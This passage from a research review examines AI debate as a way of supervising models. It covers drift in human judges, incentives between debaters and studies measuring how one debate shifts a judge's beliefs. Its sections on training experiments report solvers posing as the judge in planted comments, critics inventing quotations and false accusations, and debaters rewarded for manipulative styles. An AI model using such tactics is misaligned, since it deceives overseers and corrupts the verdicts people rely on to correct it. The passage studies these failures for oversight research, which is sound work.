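The period over which a system is optimised can also become longer without anyone planning it. Suppose a company tests two versions of its system for three months with the same thirty judges and keeps the version that wins more debates. A version that has taught the judges to like its style would have an advantage, even though no single update rewarded it for doing so. Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system optimises only for the current step.

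### Why an opponent can remove the incentive

Bob's case involves one system and no opponent. Consultancy is similar, because a consultant who makes a judge more trusting gains in every later session and no opponent loses. Debate differs because one side's gain is the other side's loss.

This is why Irving and colleagues think that debaters gain nothing by linking separate debates. They considered only the debaters' memory, but the argument also applies when the judge changes, if the debaters are equally skilled and a fair coin assigns their sides before every debate.

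Let $V(\theta)$ be the chance that the first side wins before a judge in state $\theta$ when both debaters play as well as they can. The other side wins with probability $1 - V(\theta)$. Before the coin toss, each debater expects to win with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}V(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - V(\theta)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

In the last debate of a series, each debater expects to win half the time, whatever has happened to the judge. In the second-to-last debate, neither debater can improve its chances in the last one by changing the judge, so both argue only to win the current debate. The same reasoning applies to each earlier debate, back to the first.

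This removes the incentive to change the judge for later debates, but debaters may still change the judge while trying to win the current one. It also doesn't give either debater a reason to protect the judge's original values.

### Where the zero-sum argument fails

The coin toss matters because a debater who changes the judge must be as likely to suffer from the change as to benefit. Suppose a change raises one side's chance of winning by $\delta$ in every later debate and lowers the other side's by the same amount. A debater who will argue the favoured side with probability $q$ gains, on average,

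$$q\delta - (1-q)\delta = (2q-1)\delta$$

in each later debate. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.05, and that making the change uses up time in the current debate and lowers the debater's chance of winning it by 0.1.

| Chance of arguing the favoured side ($q$) | Average gain per later debate | Later debates needed to come out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | Never |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 0.03 | 4 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 3 |

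$q$ equals 1 when roles are fixed, as in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, where one side always wrote the solution and the other always attacked it. Their judge was frozen, but if the judges had been people who returned every week, a critic would have gained by making them more suspicious of solutions in general.

Using the same model for both roles does not solve this. The prompt tells the model which role it has, so it can learn to encourage suspicion as the critic and trust as the solver. Kenton and colleagues found that the reward for a role can override the instructions for it. One of their prompts told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. The critic often conceded early in training, but by late training it rarely did and behaved the same way as a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the solution.

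The solver has a reason to resist the critic, since it loses whatever the critic gains. But the solver gains most from a judge who is more trusting than before, so neither role benefits from leaving the judge unchanged. Their efforts cancel out only if both are equally effective. If people learn suspicion more easily than trust, the judge will become more suspicious.

Even when a coin assigns the speaking order, debaters who choose their own answers may be able to predict what they will argue. Irving and colleagues allow this choice so that nobody has to lie. A system that usually defends the more detailed answer would benefit from a judge who has come to value detail. This gives it an advantage over opponents with different habits, but not over a copy of itself. For example, Irving and colleagues mention training against a pool of older versions, which can stop debaters from forgetting how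 to expose lies. If the judge has grown used to the newest version's style, that version has an advantage over the older ones.

Rewards for something other than winning the debate can remove the conflict between the debaters. Irving and colleagues considered giving both debaters extra reward when both are honest, but they warn that the two could then collude on a consistent set of lies. An ordinary feedback form could create a similar problem. Suppose judges also rate each debate for clarity out of ten, and developers add 0.1 to both debaters' rewards for every point. If judges become more generous and the average rating rises from 6 to 8, both debaters receive 0.2 more per debate, and neither has a reason to object. This is the same as Bob's case, except that two systems are influencing the same person.

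Some outside rewards don't encourage debaters to change the judge. Kenton and colleagues penalized overly long critiques and badly formatted answers, so the two debaters' rewards no longer added up to a constant. But a program applied those penalties, so changing the judge would not have altered them.

### Drift that nobody gains from

The training target can change even when no debater gains by changing it. Suppose people judge a batch of debates, developers fit a reward model to their verdicts, and the debaters train against that model. The same people then judge a new batch, and the developers refit the model.

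Suppose also that stories about patients who felt patronised are easier to write than stories about patients who misread medical advice. Both debaters use more of the easier stories, whichever answer they are defending. Each batch raises the judges' weight on usefulness by 0.03, so after $k$ batches it is

$$w_k = 0.4 + 0.03k$$

With the original scores, full information beats referral once the weight passes 0.5. If developers refit the reward model only to the newest verdicts, the system switches after four batches, when the weight is 0.52. If they pool all the verdicts and the reward model learns the average weight, which is $0.4 + 0.015k$ after $k$ batches, the system still switches, but after seven batches.

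In this example, a fair coin assigns the sides and each update covers one debate, so the incentives described above are absent. The change is a side effect of which stories are easy to write. Carroll and colleagues would still say there was an incentive for influence if every optimal policy had this effect on judges. They define the term broadly, by comparing how a person's standards develop under the best policies with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. Even an objective that rewarded only random behaviour could count, if that behaviour happened to change people. Other researchers use "incentive" only when the influence helps to earn the reward.

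The narrower use makes it easier to choose a remedy. Assigning sides at random and rewarding debaters only for the current debate remove the gain from changing a judge, but they have no effect on changes that brought no gain. To stop those, developers have to change what judges read, how long they serve or which verdicts are used to train the reward model.

Never refitting the reward model would keep the old target, but debaters that train for a long time against a fixed reward model find its errors. Kenton and colleagues list updating the reward model during training as one alternative to debate for limiting this problem. New verdicts can correct the reward model's errors, but if the judges have changed, those verdicts also bring the change into the target. Developers who refit therefore need a way to tell which disagreements between the reward model and the new verdicts come from a faulty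 model and which from a changed judge.

### What training does to a judge that cannot change

The published training experiments mostly concern judge hacking. Arnesen and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about short stories. One debater defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, further trained on verdicts that people had given in earlier debates, and it could see only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Without that further training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

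Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, although the reward never depended on which answer was correct. Consultants, which argue without an opponent, also became better at persuading the judge, but the judge's accuracy did not improve. This was early evidence that more persuasive models can help a judge when they have to argue against an opponent.

Kenton and colleagues tested a newer model on a harder task, in which the solver had to find its own answer. The debating model was in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the frozen judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge model got about 66% of the problems right when it tried to solve them itself. The debating model started slightly below that score and soon passed it, so the judge was then weaker than the model it supervised.

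The experiment compared three kinds of training. In the baseline, the model wrote solutions and the judge scored them. In debate, the judge also read a critique. In the third, a program rewarded the model for matching the known answer, which the other two never used as a reward. The third kind gives a rough upper limit on what training on a judge's verdicts could achieve.

| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
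|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the upper limit:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 0.45$$

The gain is only about two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues give more weight to what happened after the peak. As training continued, the baseline's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, but accuracy with debate stayed near its peak. On questions without known answers, developers cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so they would not know when to stop training the baseline.

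To track hacking, Kenton and colleagues measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions that the judge accepts, and $c$ and $d$ are the corresponding numbers that it rejects. Suppose 75 out of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts all of those plus 20 of the 25 wrong ones. It is right 80% of the time, but its coefficient is only about 0.40 because it rejects only 5 of the 25 wrong solutions. This measure fell steadily in the baseline but held up for much longer in debate.

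The baseline model used crude tricks, such as posing as the judge or the critic in comments it added to its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

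These tricks also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, the model rewarded for matching known answers did much worse on new problems than on the training problems. The gap was smaller for the model that had learned to persuade the judge. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. So even a few problems where hacking works could affect the model's behavior on many others.

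Debate took longer to reach its peak because Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and because only half of each batch taught the model to solve problems. They ran the baseline three times, debate four times and the upper limit once. They estimate a 99.87% chance that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

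### Critics that hack the judge

A critic is a second system that can exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training with current models and rules, unless developers restrict the players. They base this partly on early runs in which a critic with no word limit dominated.

The critic's behaviour remained mixed even with a limit. It pointed out real gaps in the solver's reasoning, but it also complained about ambiguities in the question, such as whether a number had to be real. These complaints seldom won a majority of the judge's votes, but they sometimes won a few, and the graded reward gave the critic credit for those. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, the critic made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question.

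Training removed some bad behaviour but not all of it. In one test, a solver prompted to give wrong answers learned to ignore the prompt and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training because the judge kept believing them, though the solver's accuracy still improved.

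Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment that trained a Qwen3-30B model on easier mathematics problems. In that experiment, the model's solutions also became more accurate while judge hacking got worse. The critic learned to condemn solutions in harsh language whether or not they were correct. In a version where the critic spoke last, it first agreed that a solution looked right, then called it wrong when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Such a judge can still train the solver as long as good solutions do slightly better than bad ones, but its verdicts don't reliably show whether a particular answer is right.

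The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team restricted the model's hidden reasoning. They consider their own setup more realistic because their model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions.

Researchers also disagree about how much training the critic helps. Kenton and colleagues found that debate with an untrained critic did no better than the baseline, and concluded that the solver and critic must learn together. Another group approximated training by generating many responses and keeping the best. They found that having a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic added little. That method can select only from responses the model already produces, so it may miss what a critic would learn over a long training run.

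Teaching a critic to persuade a judge of the truth is also harder than one might expect. Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether that meant supporting the solution or attacking it, but the critic improved only slowly. When they rewarded the same model for saying whether a solution was correct, it learned to do so reasonably well. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn which explanations work.

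### Exploiting a judge and changing one

A verdict depends on the transcript $t$ and the judge's state $\theta$. In judge hacking, training finds a transcript that wins even though the answer is wrong, whereas judge drift affects the verdict by changing $\theta$.

A change in the judge and a change in what it reads can look alike from outside. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, the judge's weights were fixed, but its assessments grew shorter and shallower during training, entirely because the solutions it was reading changed. A human judge who was tired or had been won over might show the same pattern.

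This distinction affects whether a critic can help. A judge who believed a false quotation will usually take back the verdict after learning it is false, so the critic earns reward by exposing it. But a judge whose values have changed may learn exactly how they changed and still stand by the verdict, in which case the critic earns nothing for pointing out the change. Comparing verdicts with known answers can reveal hacking in mathematics, but there is no known answer to how much weight a judge should put on caution. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones on subjective questions.

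With human judges, hacking may also turn into drift. Suppose a judge favours long critiques by mistake and would be embarrassed to learn of it. After reading several hundred long critiques and voting for most of them, the judge may come to believe that a good critique has to be long. Pointing out the habit would then no longer change the verdict, because the judge would consider length a proper standard.

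## Measuring how one debate moves a judge's beliefs

Judge drift builds up over many debates, but researchers first need to know how a single debate changes a judge's beliefs. Factual questions are the easiest place to start because, when a judge switches answers, a researcher can look up whether the new answer is right.

### The before-and-after procedure

A researcher can measure the effect of a debate on judges' beliefs in six steps.

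1. Choose questions that have known answers but that the judges probably can't answer.
2. Ask each judge for an answer and a confidence rating before showing any arguments.
3. Assign judges at random to debate or consultancy. Consultants defend the right answer half the time.
4. Assign answers to debaters at random, and run every question in both speaking orders.
5. Ask the same question again, with the same confidence scale.
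6. Count the judges who moved from wrong to right (corrections) separately from those who moved from right to wrong (reversals).

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used an early version of this procedure. Nineteen people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. The questions were about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Judges gave a probability for each answer at the start and updated it every round, and they received a score of

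$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05t$$

where $p$ is the final probability they gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times they asked for another round. This rule rewards judges for reporting what they really believe. Leaving aside the charge for extra rounds, a judge who is 70% sure can expect a score of −0.88 by reporting 70%, but only −1.35 by exaggerating to 95%.

Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancy with a person. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges at the time, and dishonest AI consultants fooled them in only 13% of cases, compared with 40% for dishonest human consultants.

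In 91% of these sessions, judges started between 45% and 55% sure of either answer, so the experiment could not show how debate affects someone who already has an opinion. Judges also chose when to end the debate. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other. Later studies used a fixed number of rounds.

Asking judges for an answer before the debate may affect their final answer. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, found evidence that attitudes become more extreme partly because people keep stating them. A judge who has just written down "80% sure" might likewise become more attached to that answer. Researchers can test for this by asking only a random share of the judges beforehand and comparing the two groups' final answers.

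Some judges would also change their answers without hearing any arguments, as Keswani and colleagues' participants did. A third group that answers twice with nothing in between would show how much of the movement is noise.

### Why accuracy alone is not enough

Suppose 100 judges hear one debate, another 100 hear a different one, and half of each group starts with the right answer.

| | Right before | Corrected | Reversed | Right after |
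|---|---|---|---|---|
| First debate | 50 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Second debate | 50 | 35 | 25 | 60 |

Accuracy rises by ten points in both cases, because it depends only on the difference between corrections $c$ and reversals $r$ among $n$ judges:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{c - r}{n}$$

No judge switched from the right answer to the wrong one after the first debate, but 25 did after the second, half of those who had started with the right answer. If those verdicts were used as a training signal, the debater defending the wrong answer in the second debate would have earned reward from those 25 judges.

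The second result is also weaker evidence that debate helps. McNemar's test, the usual test for before-and-after answers, ignores everyone who gave the same answer twice and calculates

$$\frac{(c - r)^2}{c + r}$$

If corrections and reversals were equally likely, this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. It is 10 for the first debate and about 1.7 for the second, so the second debate's ten-point gain could easily be luck.

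### Corrections and reversals among human judges

Carro and colleagues followed most of this procedure. They had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debate itself about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant judged only one debate, so earlier debates could not influence the verdict.

Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they have not. They then chose between two specific statements on the same topic, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it merely funded research and gave up. They read a debate about the specific statements, then chose between them again.

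The percentages in the appendix to Carro and colleagues' paper convert to the following numbers of judges.

| | Judges | Right before | Corrected | Reversed | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 19 | 4 | 53 (57.6%) |
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 (51.25%) | 16 | 18 | 39 (48.75%) |

The improvement after debate has a p-value of .028, corrected for the number of tests, meaning a change at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if debate had no effect. The small decline after consultancy was not significant.

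Debate and consultancy corrected almost the same share of judges, 21% and 20%. But among judges who had been right at the start, 18 of 41 were talked out of their answer by consultants, compared with 4 of 38 in debates. In this experiment, having an opponent mainly helped judges who were already right keep their answer.

Luck at the start is unlikely to explain the debate group's whole gain. The group started ten points lower, which left more room for improvement, and a group that starts low by bad luck tends to do better the second time. However, if judges had simply guessed again, about 19 of the 38 answers that were right at first would have become wrong, but only 4 did.

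The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. Final accuracy differed by about nine points, but the groups were so small that the 95% interval for that difference runs from roughly −6 to 24 points. The judges' roles also differed, with consultancy judges questioning the consultant and debate judges only reading a finished exchange.

Most of the corrections came from people who started with the wrong general belief. Debate raised their accuracy from 20% to 44%, so more than half still chose the wrong specific statement afterwards.

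Judges' confidence was a poor guide to how much they had learned. It rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after consultancy, where accuracy did not improve, and only from 58 to 68 after debate. But within the debate conditions, more confident judges were right more often. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or higher were right 75% of the time, though they made up only 28% of the judges.

### Whether the benefit carries over to related questions

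A belief that a judge picks up in one debate may affect verdicts in later debates on related subjects. That would be useful if the belief is true, but a false belief would cause drift beyond the original question.

Carro and colleagues tested this with another 89 people. These judges answered a specific question on one of ten topics and read the debate about it, then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, a judge who had read the debate about the 1970s might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. If the debate had convinced the judge that supersonic airliners existed, the second question should be easier.

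Accuracy was 50.56% on the first question and 58.43% on the second. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit of debate appeared to carry over, but the p-value is 1.0. They could not use McNemar's test because the two questions differed, so they tested whether accuracy on the second question was above 50%. Before correction, 52 right answers out of 89 gives a p-value of about .14. Their correction for multiple tests, which caps p-values at 1.0, raised it to that limit.

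The 95% interval for accuracy on the second question runs from 49% to 67%, which is consistent with either no benefit or a large one. A p-value of 1.0 therefore doesn't prove that nothing carried over.

Carro and colleagues also report that final accuracy was nearly the same whether judges answered the original question or a related one. But the interval for that difference runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, so the true difference could be large.

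Even a significant result could have meant only that the second questions were easier, since none of these 89 judges answered them without reading a debate first. The appendix lists 18 judges who went from wrong to right and 11 who went from right to wrong, but each judge's two answers were to different questions. A judge could be right about the 1970s and wrong about the accident without changing any belief.

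A better test would give the second question to two random groups of judges, only one of which had read the debate. Researchers would need about 600 judges in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an eight-point benefit.

### Judges who already hold a view

Carro and colleagues deliberately chose topics on which people have weak opinions. Strong opinions change how people read evidence. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 48 students who supported or opposed capital punishment. They showed each student two studies of whether the death penalty deters crime, one that seemed to confirm the student's belief and one that seemed to contradict it. Students on both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and they reported matching shifts in their beliefs. Psychologists call this biased assimilation, and it means that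 two people can read the same balanced evidence and end up disagreeing more.

Edwards and Smith (1996) found in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* that people spent longer on arguments that contradicted their beliefs and came up with more objections to them, and so rated them as weaker. A debate judge who does this may look careful while examining only the side they disagree with.

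Later researchers confirmed the bias but questioned how often it polarises people. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation, as well as polarisation when people reported how their attitudes to capital punishment had changed. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* reports that people with moderate views only occasionally become more extreme after reading mixed evidence. Some apparent polarisation comes from people who start with no view and then form one.

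Debate researchers should report results separately for judges who start on different sides, since opposite shifts can cancel out in the average. They should also compare judges' answers from before and after the debate, because judges who say they changed their minds may be wrong.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, did both. From 650 survey respondents they chose 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. Both groups judged specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite both reliable sources and misinformation. Judges could question the AI in both debate and consultancy, and there were 448 sessions of each.

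| Judges' beliefs | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

The accuracy improvements that Rahman and colleagues describe for debate, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are measured against consultancy. Compared with their own earlier answers, both groups improved by about seven points after debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate. Neither debate's 4.7-point advantage among sceptics nor the difference between the two groups' advantages was statistically significant.

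The mainstream judges' corrections and reversals follow the same pattern as in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Debate and consultancy each corrected about 15% of the judges' answers, but consultancy reversed 22.9% and debate only 8.6%. Two experiments with different topics and AI models therefore suggest that an opponent helps mainly by preventing reversals.

Rahman and colleagues also compared honest and dishonest consultants and found the honest ones more persuasive. Judges who had been wrong switched 75% of the time when a lone consultant argued for the right answer, but judges who had been right still switched 51% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one.

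Judges' confidence became more accurate after debate and less accurate after consultancy. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's confidence in verdict $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. A judge who always reports 50% scores 0.25. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. After talking to a consultant, judges would have scored better by reporting 50% every time.

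The comparison is seriously flawed because Rahman and colleagues did not assign judges to the two conditions at random. All 68 people did the consultancy sessions first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Debate judges were therefore more practised and probably better at judging arguments, which could account for some of debate's advantage. They also judged an average of 8.8 debates each, so earlier debates may have influenced their later verdicts.

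### What manipulative style does to verdicts

The debaters in these two studies mostly argued from evidence. When Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the persuasion tactics in their transcripts, citing conflicting evidence was by far the most common, and appeals to emotion were rare. The researchers had told the debaters to win but had not trained them to, and a debater trained with rewards for winning verdicts may learn other methods.

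To test what such methods could do, Liu and colleagues wrote AI debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most versions, they rewrote one side's arguments in one of four styles, each meant to exploit a common bias in human judgment. They applied these styles to the true side as often as to the false one. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit, with a small bonus for being right.

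The overall shift towards the manipulative side was 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, since only 72 to 76 people saw each style. The experiment also could not show whether one style works better than another.

The first speaker won 66.9% of verdicts when using the manipulative style and 49.7% when the opponent used it. The 8.6 points are half of that 17.2-point gap. When neither side manipulated, the first speaker won 70.8% of verdicts. This is slightly more than the 66.9%, but only 72 people read those debates, so the difference could be chance. Still, the results are stronger evidence that it matters which side manipulates than that manipulation works better than a plain argument.

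Liu and colleagues also chose their debates for effectiveness. They showed each one to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model switched towards the manipulative side and none switched away. Otherwise they rewrote it and tried again. The 8.6 points therefore don't measure how much an average manipulative argument would sway people. But debate training also selects arguments that win verdicts, over far more attempts, so screened debates may represent trained debaters' arguments better than unscreened debates would.

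Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Participants were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, each story always had the same speaking order, and the two stories in which the true side spoke first may have been easier. Among participants who explained their verdicts, 72% and 66% were right on those two stories, compared with 51% and 29% on the others. With only four stories, nobody can separate the effect of speaking first from that of the story. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by running every debate in both orders.

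Participants were bad at noticing manipulation. About 55% reported biased argument in the manipulated debates, but so did 49% in the debates without manipulation. Only 30% correctly identified the manipulative side. These participants sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Spotting the manipulation may have helped them resist it, but they answered this question after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already voted against it. Even participants who chose one of the top two of seven confidence ratings were right less than half the time, unlike the most confident judges in Carro and colleagues' debates.

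Liu and colleagues asked for a verdict only after the debate, so they avoided any effect of asking beforehand but could not count corrections and reversals. If manipulation moved ten people one way and two the other, their method would detect only the net change of eight.

### How debate can raise accuracy and still reward manipulation

These results are compatible because average accuracy and openness to manipulation are different quantities. Suppose judges are right half the time before a debate, and that after a plain debate they are right 70% of the time on a clear question and 55% on a close one. Suppose also that a manipulative style raises the chance of winning by nine percentage points for whichever side uses it.

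| Who uses the style | Accuracy on the clear question | Accuracy on the close question |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 70% | 55% |
| Only the honest side | 79% | 64% |
| Only the dishonest side | 61% | 46% |
| Both sides | 70% | 55% |

If a coin toss decides which side uses the style, average accuracy on the clear question is still 70%, halfway between 79% and 61%. The same is true of the close question. Someone who looked only at average accuracy would conclude that debate works and see no sign of manipulation.

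However, honest and dishonest debaters both gain nine points from the style, so training would teach it to both. If it works equally well for both, accuracy returns to where it started, although judges now read manipulative arguments from both sides. If it works better for lies, or if one debater learns it first, accuracy falls. The drop matters most on close questions, where the wrong answer wins 54% of the time when only the dishonest side uses the style, so training rewards the wrong answer more often than the right one.

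Carro and colleagues acknowledge that, because their debaters defended assigned statements, the experiment tested how debate performs on average rather than against the most misleading claims a debater could find.

Researchers could measure both quantities by combining the two designs. They would record each judge's answer before the debate, then randomly choose whether the honest side, the dishonest side or neither uses a manipulative style. The main result would be the share of initially correct judges who end up wrong in each version. If that share is much higher when the dishonest side is manipulative, training can reward a debater for misleading judges, even if average accuracy across all debates has gone up.

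## Measuring changes that last and changes in values

Most debate experiments test one debate at a time, on a question of fact, and ask for a verdict as soon as it ends. Even Rahman and colleagues' judges averaged fewer than nine debates each. Someone who judges ten debates each workday will have judged about 400 after two months. The experiments can't show whether that person's beliefs would keep changing, whether they would revert during a holiday, or whether the person would come to weigh usefulness and caution differently.

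The closest evidence comes from people who talked to persuasive chatbots, took part in citizens' deliberations, attended ethics classes or competed in debates. Most of them heard only one side, once, whereas a paid judge hears both sides many times, so these results need adjusting before they are applied to paid judges.

### Conspiracy beliefs after one conversation

The best-known evidence that a short AI conversation can have lasting effects comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). People described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against it with evidence chosen for that person. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

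In 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the article. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that a code-merging error had added extra rows to the public dataset, and that the analysis had applied the screening criteria inconsistently. The corrected data from Costello, Pennycook and Rand, released that September, cover 748 people in the first study and 1,346 in the second. The estimated reduction is still about 20%. Only the first study included follow-ups, after ten days and two months, so the evidence that the effect lasts comes from only part of the total sample. The immediate effect seems reliable. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

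Related experiments show that these are mostly changes in belief, which better evidence can undo. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud, and found that arguments tailored to their values worked no better than arguments tailored to their information. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI with permission to lie could raise belief in a conspiracy as well as lower it, and that a later correction reversed the rise.

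Whether an argument about one case affects how people decide the next also matters for judge drift. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this after two real events. In the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, an AI argued with 235 people who suspected a plot, and their belief fell about 7 points out of 100 relative to a control group. When a gunman was found near Trump two months later, the researchers surveyed 270 believers from the original experiment. Those who had heard the AI's arguments had about half the odds of saying that the truth would stay hidden from most people, compared with those who hadn't.

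The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,042 believers after the activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025. About a month later, 872 of them answered questions about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. The earlier conversation had no detectable effect on their suspicions about the shooting. It lowered belief in other popular conspiracies by 3.3 points, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned.

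Costello, Rabb and colleagues also used a persistence analysis from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). It measures how much of each person's immediate change, whatever its cause, is still visible later. For Kirk, 12% of the change showed up in beliefs about the church shooting and 19% in beliefs about other conspiracies. Costello's team treats these figures as suggestive, because something else could have affected both the immediate change and the later answers.

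A debate judge would hear an opponent answer each of these arguments, so any one debate should shift the judge less. But the Trump result suggests that arguing about one event can make people less suspicious of another. A judge who became more or less suspicious in general would decide many unrelated debates differently.

### How quickly political persuasion fades

Political attitudes seem to return towards their starting point faster. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports an effect of only 0.8% one week after people talked to an AI about party preferences. But in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that much of the effect remained a month after UK adults discussed political issues with GPT-4o for about nine minutes on average.

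*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. The study compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters, on ten UK policy questions. Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the people they had tried to persuade rated the same policies again. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a shorter test, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which they had told to present social media favourably to some of the participants.

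| Persuader | Time until follow-up | Effect at once | Effect later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praising social media (Velez and colleagues) | 3 weeks | 0.168 standard deviations | 0.101 | 60% |
| GPT-4o on UK politics (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) | 1 month | not comparable | not comparable | 36–42% |
| Several AI models on UK policy (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) | about 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
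| Human persuaders on the same policies | about 10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

The studies used different models, topics and scales, so the last column shows only roughly how the effects decay over time. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did not preregister their follow-up. They measured a remaining effect of 0.4 points for human persuaders, but the true effect could be zero.

Survey participants go home and hear other views, but a judge who returns each week hears more debates before the last change in opinion has faded. Balanced debates may cancel out earlier changes, but if one kind of argument keeps winning, the debates may renew those changes.

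### Whether small shifts add up

Suppose each week of judging moves a judge's answers by $s$ points in the same direction, and a share $k$ of any shift survives until the following week. After many weeks, the total levels off at

$$s + sk + sk^2 + \dots = \frac{s}{1-k}$$

If 39% of a shift survives a month and it fades at a constant rate, $k$ is about 0.80, and weekly shifts of one point would level off at a total of about 5 points. If 14% survives ten months, $k$ is about 0.96, and the total would level off at about 23 points. The true total is probably between the two, since persuasion appears to fade quickly at first and slowly later. The calculation also assumes that hearing an argument for the tenth time moves a judge as much as hearing it for the first time, which nobody has shown.

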